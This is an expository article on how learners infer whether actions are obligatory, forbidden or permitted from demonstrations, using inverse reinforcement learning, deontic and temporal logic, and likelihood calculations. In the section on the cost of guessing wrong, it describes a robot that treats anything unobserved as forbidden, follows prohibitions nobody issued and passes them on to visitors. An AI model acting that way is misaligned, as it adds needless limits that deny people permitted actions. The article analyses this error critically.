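# Telling obligations, prohibitions and permissions apart in behavioral demonstrations

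## What a demonstration records and what a rule says

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns a behavior from records of people carrying it out. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to perform than to describe, such as driving. People follow rules when they perform such tasks. Drivers stop at red lights, customers join the back of a queue, and museum visitors keep their hands off the paintings. A machine that works among people must learn these rules as well as the task, including whether each rule requires, forbids or allows an action, but the records contain only what people did. Work on this problem draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behavior.

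### Walkers, routes and rewards

Suppose people can walk from a campus gate to the library across a lawn in 2 minutes, by a gravel path in 3, or by the road in 6. Over several weeks, a camera records which way each person goes, and nobody in the recordings walks on the lawn.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them, used as material for learning. Researchers call the situations states and the whole sequence a trajectory. For a walker, the states are places (at the gate, halfway along the gravel, at the library door) and the actions are the moves between them. A policy links every state to the action the person takes there, or to the probability of each action. A reward function gives states and actions a numerical score, and researchers usually assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect as much reward as possible. For someone in a hurry,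 the function might deduct a point for every minute spent walking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it, starts from a set of demonstrated trajectories and looks for the reward function that best explains them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes a common version in a review of research on how people choose routes. The algorithm compares how much of each feature (such as minutes walked or steps on grass) appears in the demonstrations with how much would appear if people followed the current guess at the reward, and it adjusts the guess until the two match. A simpler technique, behavior cloning, copies the policy directly without inferring a reward. But a reward function is often a far more compact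 description of behavior than the policy, a point that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper. A reward function can also be used in new settings. For example, engineers have used rewards inferred from expert drivers to guide self-driving vehicles on roads that the experts never drove.

Many reward functions fit the same behavior. People's choices show how much they value an option only relative to the other options open to them, and when a model leaves out a constraint they were under, the learned reward can reflect that constraint as if it were a preference. A ban on walking on the grass may then be learned as a low reward for grass, just as a dislike of grass would be. Some methods therefore learn constraints separately from the reward, as sets of states the demonstrator never enters or actions the demonstrator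 never takes, whatever the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that a simple reward function plus a few hard constraints explains expert behavior more easily than one complicated reward function does. But such constraints don't include the reason for the avoidance, so a wall across the lawn would produce the same constraint as a rule against crossing it.

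### Obligatory, forbidden, permitted

A rule makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation, and this is called the action's deontic status. Leaving out an obligatory action is a violation, as is doing a forbidden one. Any obligation can be restated as a prohibition, and vice versa. Georg Henrik von Wright points out in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, that what one ought to do is what one must not leave undone. For example, an order to close the door is a prohibition on leaving it open. An action is permitted, in the most basic sense, if no rule forbids it.

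A logician can define any two of the three notions from the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation, the usual choice. In the equivalences below, O, F and P stand for "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permitted", and p stands for an action.

| Status of p | From obligation | From prohibition | From permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(p) | F(not p) | not P(not p) |
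| Forbidden | O(not p) | F(p) | not P(p) |
| Permitted | not O(not p) | not F(p) | P(p) |
| Optional | neither O(p) nor O(not p) | neither F(p) nor F(not p) | both P(p) and P(not p) |

The fourth row is there because "permitted" is ambiguous. Strictly, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but people who contrast the permitted with the required usually mean the optional, which one may either do or not do. Every action is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, provided that obligations never conflict. If the head gardener orders everyone off the lawn while a fire warden orders everyone onto it, going onto the lawn is both obligatory and forbidden.

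Deontic logic also differs from the logic of necessity in that what is necessary is true, but people neglect their obligations and do forbidden things. Seeing someone do something therefore doesn't prove that it is permitted. Many learning methods avoid this problem by assuming compliant demonstrations, in which nobody breaks any rule in force. Under that assumption, whatever a demonstrator does is at least permitted, and whatever she leaves out is at least not obligatory. But we still can't tell whether what she did was obligatory or optional, or whether what she left out was forbidden or optional.

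Permission has a further division of its own. An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it. Von Wright wanted both notions because nobody can draw up a list of all possible acts. New kinds of act keep appearing, and any lawgiver will have given no thought to most of them. Someone who rides an electric scooter over a lawn whose regulations predate electric scooters may have broken no rule, yet no authority has considered the matter and decided to allow it. The equivalences in the table hold for weak permission. Whether strong permission also reduces to "ought" and "must not" is open to debate; von Wright's suggestion is that an authority that permits an act promises not to interfere with it, so that the permission becomes a prohibition on the authority. He also allows for firmer grades, such as a right, where other people must not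 hinder the holder either. (Logicians use "strong permission" in a second sense too, as *obligation free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* warns.)

A sign reading "Visitors may cross the lawn" gives strong permission. If a lawn has no sign and no regulation, crossing it is only weakly permitted. Crossing either lawn breaks no rule, and the footage would be identical.

### Rules, regularities and dislikes

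People regularly do many things that no rule requires. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not perform, an action in a certain context, if enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so this is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people also demand it of others.

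A camera can record people following a norm, which is the first half of that definition. It is harder to record them demanding that others follow it, especially where the norm works well. Violations often bring a sanction, meaning a rebuke, penalty or correction, but Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed one. They also point out that people who obey a requirement do something an onlooker can see, whereas people who obey a prohibition typically leave nothing to see.

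Much regular behavior that no rule governs is a matter of convenience. Humans walk upright, for example, because their anatomy makes it comfortable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises this difficulty against Scheutz and Little's proposal to learn what an agent ought to do by applying inverse reinforcement learning to observed behavior. A person who takes the elevator to the tenth floor instead of the stairs is not following a norm, and a method that counts such choices as norms will produce so many false positives that the real norms are hard to find. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) contrasts a road full of potholes with one where the police strictly enforce the speed limit. Cars may drive slowly on both. The paper assumes that every driver knows about the potholes, which are part of the physical world, but a newcomer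 may not know about the police.

A dislike is a person's own reason against a permitted action, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Someone may keep off the grass because it soaks her shoes. If every walker feels the same way, the lawn stays empty even though no rule forbids crossing it. Under the definition by Malle and colleagues, this shared dislike becomes a norm if walkers start to reproach anyone who crosses and expect to be reproached if they cross themselves.

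Both dislikes and rules can give way to a good enough reason, because demands come in degrees. English expressions for them range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues suggest representing a norm's status by a number, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. People break the milder rules, and sometimes the strict ones, when enough is at stake. Rules differ from dislikes in that acting against one is a violation, even with a good excuse. A walker who crosses a forbidden lawn to catch a librarian before closing time has broken a rule, but she would have broken none if the lawn were open to walkers and she merely disliked wet grass.

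### What an empty lawn could mean

The recordings from the gate are open to at least these explanations:

- Crossing the lawn is forbidden.
- Crossing is permitted, but the walkers dislike it.
- Crossing is permitted and nobody minds it.

The first explanation is a claim about a rule, whatever the walkers feel; some of them might stay off a forbidden lawn anyway to protect their shoes. The empty lawn is some evidence against the third explanation, because the lawn is the quickest way to the library and somebody would probably have crossed it. But a handful of walkers might have followed the path out of habit, so the strength of that evidence has to be calculated as a likelihood, which depends on how many people passed and how much they wanted to save a minute.

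The same puzzle arises in reverse when everyone takes the gravel path, which may be required or only convenient. A walker can take only one route at a time, so a rule requiring the path forbids both the lawn and the road to anyone going to the library. A rule against the lawn alone leaves the path and the road optional, and people then choose the path because it is quicker than the road. We would expect everyone to take the path under either rule, and also if there were no rule and everyone hated wet shoes.

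When the evidence doesn't show whether an action is permitted, a learner has to rely on a default. Under natural liberty, whatever is not expressly forbidden is permitted, while under residual prohibition, whatever is not expressly permitted is forbidden. Walking on a lawn with no sign, for example, is permitted under the first default and forbidden under the second. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found in experiments that people can learn either default, depending on the rules they are taught. In law, the English judge John Laws assigned natural liberty to private citizens and residual prohibition to public bodies.

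Residual permission and residual prohibition are not fully symmetrical. Von Wright shows that an authority can permit everything it has not forbidden without contradicting itself, because it is consistent to permit someone both to cross a lawn and to stay off it. Unrestricted residual prohibition, which forbids everything not permitted, can be impossible to obey. If no rule permits crossing and no rule permits staying off, it forbids both. To avoid this, the default has to cover only actions, so that crossing is forbidden unless a rule permits it, while staying off remains allowed.

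### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a delivery robot learns its way around the campus from the recordings. If crossing is permitted but the robot treats it as forbidden, every delivery takes a minute longer than necessary, which is a minor problem. The problem is more serious if the robot makes the same inference about everything that nobody did on camera, because it then follows prohibitions that no one issued. If it also guides visitors, it would pass those prohibitions on to them.

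The opposite error, mistaking a prohibition for a preference, can stay hidden for a long time. If crossing the lawn is forbidden but the robot thinks people just prefer not to, it still behaves correctly while the gravel path is open. When the path closes for repairs, the robot must choose between two minutes over the grass and six by the road. The time saved outweighs what it took for a mild dislike, so it drives across. Oren and Meneguzzi note more generally that an agent that joins a society without a way to identify its norms risks violating them unknowingly.

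Mistakes about the gravel path cause the same two problems. A robot that wrongly believes the path is required will wait at the barrier even when the road is open. If the path is required but the robot thinks it is only convenient, it will take the road the first morning the path is crowded. A rule guessed correctly at one gate also may not hold at the next. When Malle and colleagues asked people which requirements applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms people named were specific to one scene.

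## Writing learned rules down: deontic operators and temporal logic

Once a robot has inferred a rule from the recordings at the gate, it must store the rule in a form it can check its plans against. A popular choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and engineers now use it to verify hardware and software. LTL can express many obligations and prohibitions, but it has no formula for a permission, so some researchers use logics with separate symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission.

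### Rules as formulas

LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step of a trajectory, such as "the walker is on the grass". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds operators that refer to other steps:

- `next p`: p is true at the following step.
- `always p`: p is true now and at every later step.
- `eventually p`: p is true now or at some later step.
- `p until q`: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

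Logicians abbreviate "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" as X, G, F and U. This F is different from the F for "forbidden". Negation links "always" and "eventually", since p is eventually true exactly when p is not always false.

The lawn rule is `always (not grass)`. It is false for a walk from the gate to the library that crosses the lawn, and true for one that takes the gravel or the road. Other rules follow similar templates, where c is a condition and d is a deadline.

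| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | `always (not p)` | Never walk on the lawn |
| Obligation | `eventually p` | Close the gate at some point |
| Obligation with a deadline | `(not d) until p` | Close the gate before reaching the library |
| Conditional prohibition | `always (if c then not p)` | Never walk on the lawn while it is wet |
| Conditional obligation | `always (if c then eventually p)` | Whenever you open the gate, close it at some point |
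| Conditional obligation with a deadline | `always (if c then ((not d) until p))` | Whenever you open the gate, close it before reaching the library |

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) distinguishes achievement obligations, which a person meets by bringing something about at least once, from maintenance obligations, which she has to meet at every moment while they are in force. Having to close a gate is an achievement obligation, while having to keep a dog on its lead is a maintenance obligation, written `always lead`. A prohibition is a maintenance obligation to avoid something.

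Deadlines matter to a learner because recordings end. If walkers must close the gate at some point, a recording that stops with the gate open doesn't prove a violation, since the walker may still come back and close it. If the rule sets a deadline, a walker who hasn't closed the gate by then has definitely broken the rule.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, build every rule from a condition, a required or prohibited state, and a deadline. Someone violates an obligation if the condition holds at some step, the deadline arrives then or later, and the required state never occurs in between. This kind of obligation is slightly weaker than the last formula in the table. If a walker opens the gate, leaves it open and never reaches the library, that formula is false, but she hasn't violated the obligation because her deadline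 never came. A prohibition ends at its deadline, as when walkers must stay off the lawn after rain until the gardener reopens it.

The same paper examines how hard it is to find such a rule from trajectories labeled by whether the system met its objective, such as avoiding collisions. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed rule is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems. Sometimes no suitable rule exists. For example, no rule of this kind can accept a trajectory through states 1, 2 and 3 and reject one that stays in state 1 for an extra step. Dell'Anna and colleagues consider only obligations and prohibitions, with no separate type of rule for permissions.

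### Why permission has no formula

A formula is either true or false of a given trajectory, so using it as a rule divides trajectories into those that conform to it and those that violate it. The formula `always (not grass)` excludes every trajectory with a step on the grass, and `eventually close` excludes every trajectory in which the walker never closes the gate.

A formula for "walkers may cross the lawn" would have to be true of every trajectory. Someone who crosses conforms to it, and so does someone who stays off, because nobody has to use a permission. All formulas that are true of every trajectory are logically equivalent, so permission to cross the lawn would have the same content as permission to ride a scooter, or as "it is raining or it is not". Adding it to a list of rules would exclude no trajectories.

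An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, so crossing the grass is permitted when `always (not grass)` does not follow from the rules. Putting "not" in front of the formula does not express this, because the result is a claim about where one person walked. `not always (not grass)` is equivalent to `eventually grass`, which is true only if the walker crosses. Used as a rule, it would make crossing an obligation.

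In LTL, a permission can be expressed only as the absence of a rule or as an exception to one. For example, if walkers may not cross the lawn except on Sundays, the formula is `always (if grass then Sunday)`, where the permission appears as a condition in the ban.

Logics that consider what else could have happened can also represent violations of a permission. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (Pace and Schapachnik, 2012) analyzes contracts in which one party's permission creates a duty for the other. If John is permitted to withdraw cash, his bank must not refuse him. The bank violates the permission by leaving him no opportunity to withdraw, even if he never tries, so detecting the violation requires knowing what would have happened if he had tried. For an action that needs nobody's cooperation, Pace and Schapachnik define permission so that no one can violate it. The bank's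 duty resembles von Wright's promise not to interfere. A gardener who promised visitors the use of a lawn and then fenced it off would break that promise even on a day when nobody came, but a recording of walkers would not show the violation.

### Two colleges, one set of trajectories

Suppose two colleges each have a lawn and a flagpole. North College has one rule, that nobody may cross the lawn while the red flag is flying. South College has the same rule and a second one, that anyone may cross when the red flag is down.

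The formula for both is `always (if red then not grass)`. If walkers can take the lawn, the gravel or the road, and the flag can be up or down, there are six kinds of walk. Both colleges accept five of them and exclude only crossing the lawn when the red flag is up. A learner could watch obedient walkers at the two colleges for years, with every legal route in use, and see no evidence that the rules differ.

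The difference matters when the rules change. If both colleges ban walking on planted ground, North College's lawn closes completely and four kinds of walk remain permitted. At South College, the new ban conflicts with the express permission. If the permission takes priority, all five kinds remain permitted. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) list preventing future prohibitions from applying as one use of express permissions. Under a default of residual prohibition, crossing under a lowered flag is allowed only at South College, because only South College has expressly permitted it.

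### The privacy act dispute

Governatori doubts that LTL is suitable for representing legal norms at all. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three provisions:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

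Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The second provision excuses the company for collecting the personal information but doesn't permit it to do so, so the company had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, from corporate lawyers to high court judges, and they all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

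He then translates the act into LTL, using "always" for prohibitions, "eventually" for permissions, and a new operator for violations that a later act makes up for. The third provision becomes two formulas, `if always (not personal) then always (not medical)` and `if eventually personal then eventually medical`. The company's conduct satisfies both, because it collected personal information, which makes the first formula's condition false, and medical information, which makes the second formula true. The other formulas also hold, because there was no court order and the company destroyed the data. The translation therefore classifies the conduct as compliant, but the lawyers disagree.

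Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that only this translation fails. "Eventually personal" means that the company will collect the information, which is quite different from being allowed to. They offer three formulas that sort every possible course of events:

- Conduct is fully compliant if, at every step, the company either has a court order or collects nothing.
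- It is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information without an order at least once, later makes up for it every time, and never collects medical information without an order.
- It is a violation if `eventually (not order and (medical or (personal and not eventually destroy)))`.

The disputed conduct falls in the last class, because the company collected medical information without an order, and the paradox is gone.

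The reply shows that LTL can separate the conduct that breaks this act from the conduct that doesn't. Governatori had conceded in his conclusion that he had refuted only one formalization, not the whole language. But the formulas no longer mention permission. The third provision depends on whether the company is permitted to collect personal information, and Alechina and colleagues replace that condition with the court order, since nothing else in the act grants that permission. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent too, the third provision would cover the change as written, but someone would have to work out the consequences for the LTL formulas and rewrite them. This is roughly Governatori's remaining complaint, that humans must do the legal reasoning before they can write such formulas. I don't think it counts against using LTL to check conduct.

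The formulas are enough for a robot that only has to avoid violations. But a robot that has to tell visitors what they are entitled to do, or revise its rules when a permission changes, needs to represent the permission itself.

According to Governatori, the paradox arises not only in LTL but also in standard deontic logic, which counts something as permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable situation. A situation with an excused violation is still acceptable in a sense, so the violation counts as permitted.

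Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, raise a different objection to reading "obligatory" as "always". Whatever is always true is true now, so if a car's duty to stay in its lane means that it is always in its lane, the duty implies that the car is there. We then can't ask what the car should do after drifting out, because "always in its lane, and not in its lane" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. This is a serious problem if the formula is supposed to state the duty, but less serious if the formula is a test that we apply to the car's trajectory from outside, as Alechina and colleagues do. A car that fails the test has violated the rule, and another formula can describe how it should recover.

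### Symbols for obligation and permission

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little write O(a,s,t) when action a is obligatory in state s during task t, and P(a,s,t) when it is permitted. Their system learns these entries from demonstrations. For someone walking to the library, P(gravel, gate, library) and P(road, gate, library) would mean that either route is allowed from the gate. The notation also combines with temporal operators. For example, `eventually O has(agent, basket)` means that at some point in a shopping trip the agent is obliged to have a basket.

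A permission now has its own entry, but that entry may still be wrong. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their system records as obligatory may just be the best one available, and one it treats as forbidden may just be suboptimal.

Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, trains a neural network to learn which situations a driver may move into next. Something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move, and permitted if it is true after at least one. Permission depends on the moves open to the driver at that moment, so driving on can be permitted even if the driver stays put. LTL's "eventually" can't express this, because it refers only to what the driver goes on to do.

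The training data came from 300 simulated drivers who obeyed every rule at a pedestrian crossing. Sulc added one written rule, that a car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is, and the assumption that some move is always permitted. A network trained on the demonstrations alone flagged none of the cars that entered on green while a pedestrian was on the crosswalk, since this never happened in the demonstrations. With the additions, the network flagged all of these cars, along with 29 percent of the cars that entered with a pedestrian one or two meters away, a case the written rule doesn't cover. It never learned that drivers may wait at a green light when pedestrians are farther away. No driver had done so, and neither the written rule nor the assumption implied it.

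### Permissions that override prohibitions

In defeasible deontic logic, a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, people must not use their cars on weekends with heavy air pollution, but they may use them in an emergency. A program reasoning with these rules concludes that driving is forbidden on a polluted weekend, but withdraws that conclusion if there is an emergency, because the emergency rule makes driving strongly permitted. Weak permission, in this logic, means only that the program can't derive a prohibition.

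Writing such an exception as an obligation causes problems. Suppose drivers must not make U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If we write the exception as a duty to make a U-turn where there is a sign, and this duty overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn around. If neither rule overrides the other, they block each other, and U-turns are only weakly permitted. A permissive rule that overrides the ban lifts it without creating a duty, and it doesn't conflict with a permission to drive straight on. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses the same kind of structure, pairing an obligation with a permission not to fulfill it under a certain condition.

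*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to constrain a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. One rule forbids the center cell, and a second overrides it by permitting the cell when a sign is green. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and the robot discarded any plan that it predicted would break them. The cube entered the center on 7.4 percent of the occasions when it could have while the center was forbidden, compared with 53.5 percent when the sign permitted it. Much of the robot's rule-breaking came from errors in predicting where the cube would end up. A single run in which the cube goes around the center is compatible with either rule, so an observer could detect the permission only by comparing the two rates.

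Software for governing AI agents uses express permissions too. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each action by a language-model agent before it takes place. Its policies contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. For example, a company can forbid agents to export regulated data, permit it for those with approval from the compliance office, and give the permission priority. A permission can also carry a duty, so that an agent may install software but must notify the head of information security. The prototype applies residual prohibition, so deleting a permission can bar agents from an action that no prohibition mentions.

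### When the best action becomes a duty

Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic derives obligations from which actions are best, so nobody has to list them. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) defines an action's expected value as the probability-weighted average value of what could follow, assuming the best choices later on. The optimal actions are those with the highest expected value, and an agent ought to bring something about if every optimal action guarantees it. If one action has an expected value of 7.5 and the only alternative has 7, the agent ought to bring about whatever the first action guarantees. A strategic version applies the same test to whole policies.

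This definition separates what an agent does from what it ought to do, since an agent can always choose a worse action. The logic also handles uncertainty. In one example, a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital ought to avoid a children's playground in at least 75 percent of its possible flights.

But on the campus, where each minute of walking loses a point, the lawn scores −2, the gravel −3 and the road −6. If nothing forbids crossing the lawn, it is the only optimal route, so walkers ought to cross it, and anyone who takes the gravel neglects a duty. If a learner infers from the recordings that stepping on the grass loses walkers 5 points, the lawn falls to −7, and the gravel becomes optimal and therefore obligatory. The learner would draw this conclusion whether the 5 points came from a ban or from wet shoes. When outcomes are certain, walkers may choose only between routes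 that tie exactly for best, so hardly anything is optional.

A defender of the logic can answer that "value" should measure how ethically good an outcome is, not how convenient it is. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) give an agent a reward for its mission, such as getting an elderly person through the morning routine quickly, and separate obligations that limit how it may pursue that mission. Their algorithm improves the policy one state at a time and considers only actions that keep the obligations satisfied, though it may find only a locally optimal policy.

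In theory, these obligations correspond to maximizing a second, "deontic" reward, but nobody writes that reward down. Makarova and Abbas point out that trying to do so may be circular, because a designer could need a formal statement of what is right to decide which outcomes deserve a high deontic reward, and the reward was supposed to provide that statement. Logicians are still developing the approach. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from the actions that maximize "expected deontic value", which combines how desirable and how likely their outcomes are.

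A learner that relies on inverse reinforcement learning has a harder task than a designer because it typically recovers a single reward from people's behavior. That reward combines rules, tastes and the value of saving time, and the learner has no separate deontic reward. If it derives obligations from the combined reward, it will treat even a choice like taking the elevator instead of the stairs as a duty.

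## Why obedient behavior does not show what is forbidden

A learner that derives duties from people's behavior confuses rules with tastes, and a better logic or algorithm doesn't cure the confusion, because it starts in the recordings. The argument is short:

1. People who obey the rules never do what is forbidden.
2. People also leave out permitted actions that they dislike or have no use for.
3. So a record in which nobody does a certain thing fits a prohibition, but it also fits a permission that nobody uses.

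The same argument works for obligations, since people do some things every time just because it suits them.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it only concerns what a record is compatible with. A fair coin can land heads 20 times in a row, but anyone who saw this would have good reason to doubt it was fair. Likewise, an empty lawn can be compatible with permission to cross it and still be strong evidence against that permission. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people would have crossed if they were allowed to.

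### Testing the premises

The first premise, that demonstrations are compliant, is false of most real crowds, and some algorithms weaken it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which every trajectory must satisfy, from soft ones, which need to hold only on average. Under a soft constraint, a walker could occasionally cross a forbidden lawn and still count as compliant, so a ban would no longer guarantee an empty lawn.

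The second premise is true of some actions, but the argument needs people to avoid them completely. Someone who hates wet shoes may still cross wet grass when running late. Liu and colleagues describe a common modeling assumption, bounded rationality, under which an expert has some chance of taking any feasible action, however poor, but never takes an infeasible one. If people behave like this, a long enough record will contain the disliked actions but never the forbidden ones. The learner then needs to know how long the record must be.

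### What 20 walks are worth

Researchers often quantify this by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the best option and choose the others less often the worse they are. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to exp(−t), where t is the time it takes in minutes. This gives exp(−2), or about 0.135, for the lawn, exp(−3), or about 0.050, for the gravel, and exp(−6), or about 0.002, for the road. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 percent.

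Suppose the camera records N = 20 walks and nobody crosses the lawn. If crossing is forbidden and everyone obeys, the probability of an empty lawn is 1. If crossing is permitted and each walker crosses with probability p, it is (1 − p)^N. The record is therefore (1 − p)^(−N) times as probable under a ban as under permission, a number called the likelihood ratio. The walkers' choices between the gravel and the road don't affect this ratio, because in the model 95 percent of those who avoid the lawn take the gravel, whatever their reason.

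| If crossing is permitted and | Chance that a walker crosses | Chance that 20 walkers all avoid the lawn | Ratio for a ban after 20 walks | Ratio after 200 walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lawn takes 2 minutes and nobody minds it | 72% | 8 × 10⁻¹² | about 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹¹ |
| the lawn takes 2 minutes, but people dislike it as much as 6 extra minutes | 0.6% | 0.88 | 1.14 | 3.6 |
| the lawn takes 10 minutes and nobody minds it | 0.09% | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

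In the first row, the lawn is a shortcut that nobody minds, so 20 walks that avoid it are enough to dismiss the idea that people may use it. In the last two rows, people either strongly dislike crossing the lawn or don't need to because it is a slow route, and the same 20 walks fit a permission almost as well as a ban. The slow route is the harder of the two to tell from a ban.

A record of walks can also rule out a mild dislike of the grass. If walkers disliked the grass as much as 2 extra minutes of walking, about a quarter of them would still cross it, so 20 walks without a crossing would favor a ban by about 400 to 1. For a dislike equal to 2.8 minutes, the same 20 walks would favor a ban by 20 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 200 walks for a dislike equal to 5.1 minutes and 2,000 walks for 7.5 minutes, so each tenfold increase in the number of walks rules out only about 2.3 more minutes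 of dislike. Ruling out a dislike equal to 12 minutes would take about 190,000 walks.

To get the probability of a ban, a learner has to combine these ratios with its prior beliefs. If it initially considered a 6-minute dislike three times as likely as a ban, it should still consider the dislike 2.6 times as likely after 20 walks. The calculation assumes the walks are independent. When people follow whoever is in front of them, 20 walks provide less evidence than 20 separate decisions would.

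Dropping the assumption of perfect obedience can even reverse the result. Suppose one walker in a hundred ignores a ban. The probability of 20 walks without a crossing is then 0.82 under the ban and 0.88 under a 6-minute dislike. After 200 walks, an empty lawn is about twice as likely under the dislike as under the ban, because people in this example break the rule more often than they act against their own taste.

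The ratio also depends on how noisily the walkers choose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a noisily rational policy with a parameter that controls how sharply people favor the better option. Halving this parameter makes the walkers more erratic and raises the ratio between a ban and a 6-minute dislike after 20 walks from 1.14 to 3.7. Doubling it lowers the ratio to 1.0009. Careless walkers are more informative than careful ones because they occasionally do things they dislike. If walkers always took the best route, anyone who disliked the grass by more than a minute would never cross it, and the ratio would stay at exactly 1 however long the camera ran.

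The same formula applies to obligations if p is the chance that people would omit an action when free to. Suppose all 20 walkers took the gravel path. One explanation is that the path is required. Another is that only the lawn is forbidden, in which case about 5 percent of walkers would take the road. The record is 2.6 times as likely under the first explanation, though a single compliant walker on the road would refute that explanation.

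### What endless recordings leave open

Skalse and colleagues, who study what a reward learner could infer from unlimited data, point out that if two reward functions lead to the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. This is harmless when both rewards would lead the learner to act correctly, but it can matter in the lawn example, where one reward might describe people who dislike grass and another might include a fear of breaking the rules.

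Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which changes to a reward leave a noisily rational expert's behavior the same. One is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. (If later rewards count for less, the discount factor multiplies Φ(s′).) Over a whole walk, the added terms cancel except those for the start and the end, so every route from the gate to the library gains or loses the same amount and walkers choose as before.

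Shaping can mislead anyone who looks for rules in a learned reward. If Φ is −5 on the grass and 0 everywhere else, stepping onto the grass subtracts 5 points and stepping off adds 5. An engineer who checked only the score for stepping onto the grass would see what looks like a heavy penalty, but the two changes cancel over a full crossing, so walkers with this reward would cross as readily as they would without the shaping. To tell whether walkers have a reason to avoid a route, the engineer has to add up the reward over the whole route.

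The other change is to the reward for state-action pairs that the expert never reaches. If no walker ever enters the lawn, the recordings don't show what people may do once they are on it, so picnics there could be encouraged or banned. The same gap affects learners that infer constraints instead of rewards. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it isn't clear how to choose between them. Even when it is certain that a ban exists, the demonstrations may not show how far it extends. If every shortcut across the lawn passes through a flower bed in the middle, banning only the flower bed would keep people who only want to reach the library off the grass just as well as banning the whole lawn.

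Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result is less bleak than it seems because their expert is noisily rational and their rewards are bounded, meaning that no penalty is infinite. They show that such an expert gives every available action a positive probability. With endless recordings, someone who merely disliked crossing the lawn would therefore eventually cross it, and only places that nobody could reach would remain unknown. In principle, then, a lawn that stays empty forever is not just disliked, though it might be fenced off rather than forbidden. But the calculation for a 12-minute dislike shows that this guarantee is of little use to someone with a few weeks of recordings.

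### Penalties that work like bans

A large enough penalty has the same effect on behavior as a prohibition. Liu and colleagues give an example with two routes, where the shorter one earns a reward of 10 and the longer one earns 9. The expert always takes the longer one. A learner can explain this with a constraint that forbids passing through some point on the shorter route, or with a penalty of slightly more than 1 for doing so. An agent that maximizes its reward will take the longer route in both cases. The two explanations can lead to different behavior when the rewards for the routes change, so varying those rewards can help to tell them apart.

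Algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning use this equivalence. The one that Kim and colleagues use gives the agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty for each unit of constraint violation. The algorithm raises the penalty while violations exceed the level the designer tolerates and lowers it when they fall below that level. The agent in the inner loop responds only to the penalty, so someone who watched it avoid the lawn and fitted a reward to its behavior could reasonably conclude that it disliked grass.

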